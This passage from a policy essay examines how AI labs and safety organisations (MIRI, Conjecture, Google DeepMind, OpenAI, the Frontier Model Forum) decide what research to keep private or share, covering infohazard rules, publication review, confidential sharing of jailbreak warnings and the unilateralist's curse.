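Data controls would do little about data that are already public. Jaime Yassif, writing for NTI, thinks that trying to remove existing information about infectious diseases would probably fail and could harm public health. She wants to focus on the very large datasets that laboratories will produce, since most of the data for future biological models do not exist yet. This is more realistic, but it means accepting that anyone can retrain models like Evo 2 with the data available now. Yassif also leaves open whether controls on human pathogens would be enough or would have to cover a much wider range of biology.

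In the United States, such controls would need new rules and new computer systems. Judd (2026) notes in a policy memo that the Federal Select Agent Program regulates who may possess certain dangerous pathogens, but not who may see their genetic sequences. Several departments also run separate databases with different contents and legal duties. A common grading system would have to work across all of them, because a researcher refused by one could otherwise try another. The researcher could also try a database abroad.

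The hardest case is a new epidemic, when the most dangerous data are also the most urgently needed. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) applies the five-level system to the early weeks of that outbreak. Scientists used the virus's published genome to start work on tests and vaccines within days. A committee that took even a week to approve each laboratory would have delayed them. The system would therefore need an emergency exception, written in advance, that says who can invoke it, because officials would have little time to agree on one after an outbreak began.

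## MIRI and Conjecture: research kept private by default

Two AI safety organisations adopted a rule that research stays private until somebody decides to release it, whereas Microsoft's team wanted to publish its study and withheld only the parts that worried it. MIRI, the non-profit where Buck Shlegeris worked, announced this rule in 2018. Conjecture, the company Connor Leahy led after keeping his copy of GPT-2 private, published a more detailed version in 2022.

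Both organisations worried more about other AI labs than about criminals. They study alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and insights into how these systems work can also help people build more powerful ones. They feared their results would speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work, before anyone knew how to control it.

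### MIRI's rule

In *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018), MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that MIRI was the first to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark was then policy director at OpenAI, which announced GPT-2 less than three months after MIRI's announcement. He thought MIRI's step was useful, if only because it would show the field what happens when an organisation does this.

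MIRI particularly wanted to protect a research programme it had begun in 2017. It was looking for a new basis for AI that would be easier to understand and direct than gradient descent, the method of gradual adjustment developers use to train today's neural networks. Soares gave no technical details, but he used two comparisons to explain why he couldn't tell whether the results would be safe to publish.

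Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and a lower limit for each number, so that the user knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's results were like this, it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering the machine learning methods that can. If MIRI's results were more like that, publishing them might eventually help people build dangerous AI, and it could take years to find out.

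Soares admitted that this danger would matter less if AGI was close, because labs would reach it with existing methods before MIRI's ideas could influence them. His colleagues disagreed about how close it was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was close.

His second reason was that privacy could help researchers think more freely. MIRI's staff said they shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet considered. They said their discussions went further at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The new rule let researchers tell colleagues about an idea first and judge its safety only when someone wanted to share it outside MIRI. The argument is sensible, but it rests on researchers' reports about themselves, and retreats may help people think for other reasons.

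Soares also thought that outsiders would get little from MIRI's unfinished work. He compared it to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which were far less useful to other scientists than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later drew from them. Writing up half-formed ideas would also take time from research. These reasons would have justified publishing less even if all the work had been harmless.

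MIRI still published some research, including mathematical work on describing an agent and its surroundings. Soares also left open the option of sharing a result only with other closed safety groups. But he did not say who would make these decisions, and he set no date for reconsidering old results.

### Conjecture's three categories

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sets out a full procedure, but only for information that could speed up progress towards AGI, such as code or techniques that train neural networks faster. Even when such a technique is already published, Conjecture wants to hide that it is using it or is interested in it. Revealing this would create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because other labs would learn which of many public ideas was worth trying.

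| Category | Who may know | Who must agree before more people can know |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals, who may include outsiders | To make it private: everyone on the project and the coordinator |
| Private | Stated groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another safety organisation | To make it public: everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outside experts |
| Public | Anyone | Nobody |

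Each secret or private project has an access document that lists who knows about it and what they may tell others. Leahy, as "infohazard coordinator", has access to every project. He and a project's leader choose the project's category at the start. Anyone can ask for a project to be secret, and Leahy has to justify a refusal. If a new project could conceivably make AI more capable, it should begin as secret.

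Conjecture limits what even its own staff tell each other because a secret becomes harder to keep as more people learn it. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that everyone does is only 21%. At 99% each, it is still only 74%. Under Conjecture's rules, staff should therefore share secrets only with colleagues who need to know, and preferably in speech, since written messages leave copies. The rules are meant to prevent accidental leaks, and Conjecture left protection against spies to separate policies.

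Anyone, including a senior leader, who deliberately breaks the rules is fired immediately. Leahy decides whether a leak was deliberate and must be open about that decision with the people who knew the secret. If he is the suspect, the next person in the line of succession decides, perhaps with outside reviewers. Conjecture promises to treat honest mistakes leniently unless they are especially serious, which gives staff a reason to report a leak quickly, while there may still be time to limit it.

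### How a finding would go through the procedure

Suppose Mina, a researcher at Conjecture, is working on a public project about how neural networks store facts. She notices that changing the order of the training examples lets a small network learn in 20% less time. She should not tell the rest of her team yet. She takes the finding to the project's leader or to Leahy, and they start a secret project to study it. The access document lists three people, and Mina moves her notes to a folder that only they can open.

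Mina then wants help from Tomas, who works for another organisation. She discusses this with the project's leader and tells the others on the list, who can object. Leahy settles any objection. If nobody objects, Leahy can still veto Tomas, though he is supposed to do so only if he has private information against Tomas. Before he is approved, Tomas describes a similar idea to Mina at a conference. She can listen, but she can't tell him what she has found, even if they may not meet again.

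Six months later, the team discovers that the effect disappears in large networks. The finding now looks harmless, and publishing it would save other researchers some wasted effort. But everyone on the project has to agree twice, first to make the finding private and then to make it public. If each person independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to a step, the chance that everyone agrees to it is 73% with three people and 35% with ten. Each helper Mina adds therefore makes the finding harder to publish. A reader pointed out this flaw in the comments on Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*.

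Under MIRI's rule, as Soares described it, Mina could have told her colleagues about the finding straight away. Conjecture's procedure limits leaks better, but staff have to judge whether an idea is dangerous before they discuss it with colleagues. This could bring back the self-censorship that MIRI was trying to remove.

MIRI may also have restricted what its researchers told each other. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, wrote about her time at the institute in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. In the discussion that followed, she recalled hearing at a meeting that researchers should not ask one another about their work. She objected, and thought MIRI might have changed the rule afterwards. Soares replied that the researchers themselves had wanted closed projects. He remembered long arguments about whether to hide only the results or also the research directions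 and the names of the people involved. Both were recalling events from years earlier, before MIRI announced its policy, and they remember differently who wanted the restrictions. But both accounts suggest that it was hard to settle what colleagues could tell each other.

### Delays and unclear authority

The most detailed criticism in the comments on Conjecture's policy came from someone at Lightcone, the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong. The commenter expected that involving outside experts would stretch decisions from days to months, and thought that a busy coordinator would hold up every project. They suggested deadlines for decisions: the same day for sharing private information, two days for adding a collaborator to a secret project, and five working days for changing a category. They also worried that Leahy would be the only person who knew everything and so would have nobody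 to consult about the company's strategy.

Conjecture also gives its staff little guidance on judging which findings are dangerous. It offers a few examples but otherwise leaves them to decide what could speed up AI, so two careful people could follow the same procedure and reach opposite decisions about the same finding.

The lack of a clear procedure also causes problems. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* discusses Kwa's time at MIRI, where he worked from September 2022 to September 2023. He wanted his small team's project to become less private as it developed, partly because the team had by then produced concrete research directions and could get feedback by sharing only the technical ideas. Soares later explained that the team owed its privacy obligations to one of its own members, Vivek Hebbar, and not to Soares, and acknowledged that he might not have made this clear to the others.

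Kwa's team also had trouble estimating the risk of sharing. Its members worried about a scenario in which sharing their ideas had a 15% chance of substantially speeding up AI, whether or not the project succeeded. Suppose that speeding up AI would do 1 unit of harm and success would do 3 units of good. With a 10% chance of success, the expected benefit is 0.30 and the expected harm is 0.15, so the project is worthwhile even if the team shares its ideas. With a 1% chance, the expected benefit is only 0.03, so the project is not worthwhile if the team shares them. Kwa remarked that it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in such work, so nobody could reliably judge whether the project was worthwhile.

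### The costs to funders and other researchers

In 2018 Soares predicted that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to hire people, raise money and get useful criticism, and would slow down researchers elsewhere. He called these costs substantial. MIRI adopted the policy partly because it ran short of money less often than before.

The figures show little clear sign of the predicted effect on funding. In its December fundraising appeal, MIRI (2019) said that it had gained eight research staff in two years, with a ninth about to start, against a goal of around ten. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) lists about $6.4 million in support that year, including $4.38 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. MIRI might have raised or hired more if it had published more, but it was not severely short of money or people.

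MIRI's funders could not see most of the work they were paying for. In December 2019 MIRI told them that it was making "steady progress" on the research it had begun in 2017, though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". MIRI disclosed this itself and held no formal fundraiser that winter, which suggests it was being honest. But honest researchers can be too hopeful about their own work for years, and a funder who sees only their summaries cannot correct for this.

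Secrecy can also let mistakes go uncorrected. Soares did not know whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard or because the underlying theory was wrong. Outside experts might have helped him find out sooner. The arithmetic Conjecture uses for leaks also applies to errors, so sharing research with fewer people reduces both the risk of a leak and the chance that someone corrects a mistake. If each careful reader has a 10% chance of spotting a serious flaw, two readers have a 19% chance and ten have a 65% chance.

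Soares had expected MIRI to lose all outside feedback. MIRI could have kept some by asking a few outside readers to review the work in confidence, much as OpenAI did when METR reviewed its tests of gpt-oss.

Researchers elsewhere couldn't learn from MIRI's failures. According to *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, MIRI's secrecy was understandable, but in some areas nobody really knew what it had tried or why it hadn't worked. Someone else could spend years on the same approach. Soares accepted that the policy would hurt collaboration with people who cared about the same problems. He invited them to get in touch or join MIRI, but that is little help to someone who doesn't know MIRI has already tried their idea.

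Conjecture hoped that written categories would improve cooperation, because two organisations with similar rules can agree in advance on what each may pass on. It also recognised that staff who couldn't talk about their work might become isolated, since many were young immigrants who mostly socialised with colleagues, and that isolated people are more likely to reveal secrets. Conjecture said it would consider not assigning people only to secret projects, but did not guarantee this. Two staff members offered to listen to anyone who was struggling.

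### What MIRI's later statements reveal

When MIRI announced that the 2017 project had failed, it said that most of its other research was private by default and that its published work was not representative of its research as a whole. Some of the staff on the failed project left, some tried to rescue it, and others moved to new experiments.

In 2018 Soares insisted that MIRI's purpose was research, not outreach. But in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, wrote that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* explained that the institute had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development. That December, a member of its communications team wrote under a forum post by Roko that MIRI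 still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

Bourgon did not say whether the nondisclosure rule was still in force, but he said MIRI was expanding its research team to explain its results better, which suggests it had become less inclined to keep its research private. MIRI now does less of the research the rule was written for, so the rule matters less either way.

The original argument for the rule has probably weakened too. Soares said that MIRI's ideas were less likely to speed up AI if AGI was already close. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years. If they were right, an account of the failed project would probably do less harm than Soares feared in 2018 and might save other researchers time. MIRI could reply that someone might still combine an old idea with modern methods, or that its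 staff have more urgent things to do than write up failures.

Outsiders can infer very little from how few results MIRI published. Suppose someone thought in 2017 that the project had a 20% chance of a major success, and that MIRI would keep 90% of such successes secret. After years without a publication, that person should still put the chance at about 18%, because they would expect silence whether the project succeeded or failed. Soares's admission of failure is much better evidence that it failed, since MIRI had good reason to prefer a success.

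However, the admission does not show that secrecy caused the failure. In MIRI's opinion, alignment researchers who published their work had not made much progress either, and no one did the same research in public for comparison. Outsiders also cannot tell whether secrecy prevented any harm, because a failed project may still contain an idea that would have helped AI developers. The experiment has therefore produced less information than Clark hoped for in 2018. MIRI could improve on this by letting a few outside researchers read the old work and report, in general terms, whether any of it was dangerous.

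### Conjecture's policy after 2022

Conjecture planned to review its policy every three months with the whole staff. One reader asked for a public report after six months, but noted that it might be difficult to write one without leaking something. The *Information Hazard Policy* is still on Conjecture's website, with the same three categories and the same promise that staff will admit to keeping secrets if someone asks them directly.

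The web page shows that Conjecture's policy is still official, but not how staff apply it. Figures such as the share of secret projects that later became public and the average time a decision took would be more informative, and would reveal almost nothing about the research. But Conjecture wants even the number of secret projects known only to people who need it, so it would have to relax one of its rules to publish such figures.

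## Google DeepMind's review of research papers before publication

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, built its reputation on publishing research but has since made publication harder. Its staff give mostly commercial reasons for the change, whereas MIRI and Conjecture kept research private because they were afraid of speeding up AI.

### What the Financial Times reported

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules on research papers. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Other outlets' summaries of the story quoted the scientists without naming them, so most of the details come from unnamed sources.

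The scientists described an embargo of up to six months on "strategic" papers about generative AI. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers also needed several approvals before publishing. It isn't publicly known who gives these approvals or on what grounds they can refuse.

Some papers were never published. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, these included papers with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and comparisons in which Gemini did badly. DeepMind also reportedly blocked some papers about weaknesses in other companies' systems because it didn't want to look hostile. Those systems included OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

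DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research and was balancing this with its strategic and competitive interests. It acknowledged that the policy had changed, so the change is well established, but the accounts of particular blocked papers come only from staff.

The staff's best example of what the new rules might stop is the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Eight Google researchers published it in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now," a current DeepMind researcher said, as quoted by Márquez in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. The paper shows how much a competitor can gain from a single Google publication, and also how much everyone else could lose if a stricter review kept such work private.

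Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that DeepMind would be less likely to release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold is a weaker example because the reported embargo concerns generative AI, and AlphaFold is of little help to a company building a rival chatbot.

Shevlane estimates that OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 delayed malicious users by about six months. Delaying a paper may protect a company from competitors better than that delay protected the public, because competitors don't know what is being withheld. But researchers can lose credit if someone else publishes first, and one told the Financial Times that not being able to publish is "a career killer".

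### Google's earlier reviews

Google was already checking papers for other reasons. In late 2020 Reuters reported that it had introduced a review for "sensitive topics". Staff protested after the company forced out two prominent AI researchers and rejected their work. ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* reports that in early 2021 executives promised a questionnaire to assess each project's risks and help scientists through the reviews. They said most papers would need no extra vetting.

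In February 2023, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told his staff to hold off sharing their work with the outside world, according to a Washington Post story excerpted by Slashdot (2023). His department had published nearly 500 studies since 2019.

Two months later, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI lab. ITdaily traces DeepMind's stricter policy to this merger, after which teams working on Gemini products got more resources than research teams. But competition with OpenAI was probably a bigger cause of the policy, because Dean gave his instruction before the merger.

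### Several tests in one review

A company reviewing a paper may check for several problems at once. Suppose researchers at a large lab find a way to make chatbots repeat passages from their training data. They try it on their company's model and two competitors' models, and their company's model does worst.

| Test | What a reviewer might ask | What might solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | Does the paper reveal how we train our model? | Remove the details, or wait until they matter less |
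| Security | Could attackers use the method now? | Wait until the developers have repaired their models |
| Harm | Do the passages contain private or dangerous information? | Remove the examples |
| Reputation | Does our model look worse than the others? | Drop the comparison, or improve the model first |
| Legal exposure | Do the passages come from copyrighted books? | Remove the examples, or withhold the paper |

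Any of the five tests could explain why a paper comes out six months late and without examples. If it never comes out, the researchers may have found a mistake or moved on to something else. Even the researchers may not know the reason, because a reviewer worried about embarrassment can ask for another security check instead of admitting that concern.

The reported decisions about papers on competitors' weaknesses are ambiguous in the same way. A delay could be ordinary coordinated disclosure, which ends in publication. But permanently blocking a paper to avoid seeming hostile protects relations between the companies and leaves the public less informed.

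Selective publication can also mislead readers even when every published paper is accurate. Suppose a lab completes 40 papers comparing its model with others, and its model wins in half of them. The lab publishes 18 of the 20 wins and eight of the 20 losses. Readers see 26 papers, and the lab's model wins in 69% of them. They can't tell that the true figure is 50% unless they know about the 14 papers the lab withheld.

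### Is there an exception for safety research?

Google does not seem to have published any rule that exempts safety research from this review. The most useful account from a named researcher is by Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at DeepMind. In *Career update* (2025), he wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" since he joined. He said he no longer felt able to do the work he thought most important, and blamed the leadership's views on scientific publishing. He had suggested to colleagues how DeepMind could better support research on security and privacy.

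Carlini's account supports the claim that the review became stricter and suggests that security research could not easily avoid it. But he was describing his own experience, which doesn't establish how often DeepMind blocked security papers.

Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2025) counts more than 300 papers on AI responsibility and safety. This rules out a general ban on publishing such work, but the total gives no information about the papers that Google delayed or refused.

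A complete exemption for safety papers would be hard to defend, because a safety paper may describe an attack that still works or reveal how the company built its model. A narrower rule could forbid reviewers from rejecting a safety paper because it is embarrassing, and require them to give the authors a written reason by a fixed date. Google could still remove trade secrets or delay a paper until the weakness it describes is fixed.

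People who leave the company may also be reluctant to explain what happened to their work. In October 2026, two researchers who had resigned over Google's military work drew attention to a clause in some British DeepMind contracts that bars staff from criticising Google for life. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has removed the lifetime restriction for new hires but has not changed existing contracts.

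British law overrides such clauses for some public-interest disclosures, such as those about crimes or dangers to health and safety. A former employee who wanted to reveal that Google had blocked an unflattering comparison might not be covered. Current staff told the Washington Post that they wanted the clause removed from their contracts too, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. One said that the clause would intimidate people even if Google couldn't enforce it.

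### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

At OpenAI, staff complained more directly that the company was protecting its reputation. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher who left in September 2025, wrote in a farewell message that his team was caught between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises the WIRED investigation that revealed the message. WIRED's unnamed sources said that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings about economic harm, such as job losses, and preferred positive ones. At least one other member of the team had left.

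OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the team also studied where AI might cause disruption. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that it was "not just a research institution". He said it also put AI into the world, so people expected it to take responsibility for the outcomes.

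Chatterji answered to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Lehane became known for managing political crises. This arrangement put the economists under an executive whose job includes protecting the company's public position, though it doesn't prove that he blocked anything.

A later New York Times story went further. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, discusses its claim, from unnamed sources, that Lehane had stopped or sidelined five lines of research:

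- AI's effects on the environment
- differences between men's and women's use of ChatGPT
- differences between cities and rural areas
- ChatGPT's influence on career choices
- long-term economic forecasts

Lehane replied on the record that OpenAI wanted to do "applied physics, not theoretical physics". This preference for practical research could be reasonable, especially for the forecasts, but it is a less convincing reason to drop a study of who uses ChatGPT, which OpenAI could do with data it already has. It also matters how far each project had got, because a company that hides a finished result is withholding evidence and not just making a budget choice, as it would be if it decided not to begin a study.

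One of the unnamed sources described a rule against publishing research about a problem before OpenAI had a solution. The rule resembles coordinated disclosure, but publishing evidence of job losses doesn't help anyone cause more of them, and the governments that would have to respond need the evidence early.

Reputation can also be a reason to publish bad news. Saunders contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which reported that junior engineers using its programming tool finished tasks only slightly faster and understood their work less well. He points out that Anthropic's brand depends partly on publishing such results.

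In June 2026 OpenAI opened some of this research to outsiders through its Economic Research Exchange. Each project gets a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for a research assistant, and access to approved usage data under a non-disclosure agreement. In its request for proposals, OpenAI (2026) promises that researchers can design and analyse their studies independently. But they must share intermediate findings and coordinate publication with the company, which checks for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context".

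The first three criteria are fairly easy to judge, but "appropriate context" is much vaguer. If a study found that firms using ChatGPT hired fewer graduates, OpenAI could reasonably ask the researchers to mention that interest rates had also risen. It could also keep asking for more context until the finding was out of date. The request for proposals sets no deadline for the review and describes no outside appeal, although a signed agreement could add both.

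### 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model

OpenAI was much more open with its mathematics. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts written by a model that it had not released or named. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented ten such results in August. In September it claimed to have solved more than 100 open problems but did not say which ones, and mathematicians complained that they could not check the claim.

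The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted, had urged AI companies to publish such results promptly and to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI released estimates of the computing used and the number of problems attempted. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The panel has not endorsed the results.

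| Claim | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| A proof is correct | Yes, by reading it, or with a computer if there is a formal version |
| A result is new and important | Yes, but specialists have to compare it with earlier work |
| The average result took computing equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro | No, this is OpenAI's estimate |
| The model needed no helpful hints | No, because the prompts are private |
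| The model often solves such problems | Only roughly, because OpenAI chose which results to publish |

The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, which came from about 4,000 problems. If each family answered one problem, the manuscripts would cover about 9% of the problems. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so this figure isn't the model's success rate.

For some proofs, OpenAI supplied a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have such a version. A person still has to check that the statement in Lean means the same as the theorem in the manuscript. Lean also can't show whether someone had already proved the theorem.

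The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, leaving 719. It keeps earlier versions public so readers can follow the corrections, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most of OpenAI's results came from one fixed procedure. Exceptions include a result about the Riemann zeta function, whose text people edited to make it easier to read.

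Mathematics suits this kind of release unusually well, because readers can check a proof without knowing who or what wrote it. They can't check a study of ChatGPT users if OpenAI keeps the data, or the test scores in its GPT-4 report. Publishing proofs also advertises what the model can do while giving competitors little help in building a similar one. OpenAI therefore gave up much less by publishing proofs than DeepMind would by publishing a new way to train Gemini. But some mathematics carries a security risk, as Anthropic and OpenAI found with cryptography.

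### Measuring openness over time

Paper counts are the easiest measure of a lab's openness, but they can't show on their own how strict its review is. DeepMind produced 12% of the most-cited AI papers in 2022, before the merger, according to a count by the search company Zeta Alpha that Sifted reported. A later fall in that share might mean that the review had become stricter, but it could also mean that other labs had improved or that DeepMind had moved researchers to products. DeepMind could also publish as many papers as before while withholding its most important ones.

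Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they disclose about their models, such as training data and computing power. The scores make it easier to compare companies, and to follow one company over time if the questions stay the same. But the index doesn't count research that outsiders never learn about, so a developer could describe its released models fully and block every unflattering paper without lowering its score.

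Labs could fill this gap by publishing each year how many papers their researchers submitted for review, how many the lab approved, how long approval took and the main reason for each refusal. If reviewers recorded their reasons honestly, this information would show whether a lab was mostly protecting the public or itself. Conjecture could publish similar figures about its secret projects.

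## Confidential sharing between companies through the Frontier Model Forum

A lab that decides not to publish a finding can still share it with competitors in confidence. A trick that bypasses the safeguards on one company's chatbot may work on others, so the lab that discovers it may want its rivals to fix their models before the public reads about it. Since March 2025, six American companies have had a formal channel for such warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by the AI industry.

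Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's website. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to a congressional committee in June 2026, lists the same six members. The Forum has the US tax status of a trade association, though it has a policy against lobbying. DeepSeek, Thinking Machines and Ai2 are not members.

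### The 2025 agreement

On 28 March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the most serious risks, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The information goes only to members and must fit one of three categories.

| Category | The Forum's examples | What a member could do with it |
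|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data | Check its own model for the same flaw |
| Threats | Likely attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack | Watch for the same attackers |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities useful for weapons or hacking, or for acting without human control | Test for the same ability before a release |

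The Forum also restricts what members may do with the information. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, running safety tests and fixing a member's own systems. Members may use shared information to create training examples that correct a known safety gap, but not for ordinary product development.

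That rule is hardest to enforce for capabilities of concern. If OpenAI tells Google that a new model can plan a difficult laboratory procedure, Google's researchers learn that this is possible, which Bostrom calls an idea hazard. They can't forget it when they go back to working on Gemini. OpenAI could reduce the problem by sharing the test that revealed the ability but not the training method.

The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it, as a commenter pointed out in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*.

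### How much the members share

There is little public evidence that members use the channel. The Forum's earliest examples of sharing were briefings on jailbreaks that Anthropic had found and on OpenAI's reports about misuse. These drew on work that the two companies published anyway, so they show little about whether members share confidential information.

In February 2026 the Forum wrote in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests whose purpose could be legitimate or harmful. In May it called the results of the first year "promising" and said they included concrete improvements in safety and security.

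Neither document gives the number of warnings or describes a flaw that a member fixed because of one. The Forum has good reason to withhold the details of an attack that still works, but it could publish totals without helping anyone carry out an attack.

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, that blocks conversations that might help someone build a nuclear weapon. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) reported that Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Forum so that other companies could build similar tools. Sharing is useful here because few companies can test such a tool with nuclear weapons experts. But the article describes only a plan, and doesn't show that another company has built a classifier using Anthropic's approach.

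The other example is distillation. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had begun using the Forum to share information about rivals who were training models on their outputs. Meserole told Congress that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, which is a safety reason to stop it. The companies also have a commercial reason, since a cheap copy takes customers away from the original.

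According to a less encouraging article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems, and employees often give this as a main reason for the lack of collaboration. Both accounts could be true if the Forum's lawyers have approved one narrow channel but engineers still can't call colleagues at other labs.

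### Why consult before a release

Warnings about jailbreaks mostly help companies fix models that people already use. Peers could also help a lab decide whether to release a model. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why it may be dangerous for each lab to decide alone.

Suppose ten labs have each developed the same dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, which leaves a 65% chance that at least one publishes it. Even if every lab is careful and well-meaning, the most optimistic one determines whether the model gets published, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

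The 65% figure assumes that the release would be harmful, that one release is enough to cause the harm, and that the labs make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same faulty test, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance of a release falls to 10%. Real labs are somewhere in between, because they use many of the same public tests but also run their own.

The release of GPT-2 followed the same pattern, whether or not the model was dangerous. Most groups that could have released a large copy held back for a while, but two students ended the delay by releasing one.

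Bostrom and his co-authors argue that people in this position should give weight to what the rest of the group thinks. They could share their reasons, agree to a vote, or become more cautious when they notice that others have held back. Suppose a lab thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or harmful before testing it, and its test is right 90% of the time. If the test indicates that the model is safe, the lab should be 90% confident that it is. If the lab then learns that two equally reliable, independent tests at other labs indicated harm, its confidence should fall to 10%.

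Silence from the other labs is much weaker evidence. They may have kept their models private to sell access, or because they had not finished testing. A confidential conversation could reveal the reason.

Consultation can also make the labs too cautious. If each lab has a 10% chance of judging a useful release harmful, and the same chance of judging a harmful one useful, the result depends heavily on who has to agree.

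| Rule for ten labs | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | Chance that the group blocks a useful release |
|---|---|---|
| Any lab may release | 65% | Almost zero |
| At least six must approve | About 0.01% | About 0.2% |
| All ten must approve | Almost zero | 65% |

Giving every lab a veto would reverse the unilateralist's curse, because the most pessimistic lab would then decide for everyone. A majority vote looks far better than either extreme, but only if the labs judge independently and honestly. Competitors have a financial reason to find fault with one another's models, and a vote would let them use those objections to delay releases.

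The safer arrangement is for a lab to show its evidence to its peers, listen to their objections and then make its own decision. The Forum's agreement could support this, since it covers dangerous capabilities. But the Forum describes sharing as voluntary, and its public account includes no requirement that members consult one another before a release.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to real consultation by testing each other's models. According to Lawfare, they used only models that were already public, possibly because they feared that working on unreleased ones would attract antitrust regulators. If so, that fear kept them from checking each other's models before release, when the results could most easily have changed the decision to release.

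### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Suppose the lab that built Larch, the imaginary model that finds software flaws, tells its rivals about a jailbreak. This technical information makes everyone's products safer. If the lab also says it will hold Larch back until March, its rivals learn something commercially valuable. If the labs all agree to wait until March, customers lose the benefit of competition between them, even if the agreement was made purely for safety.

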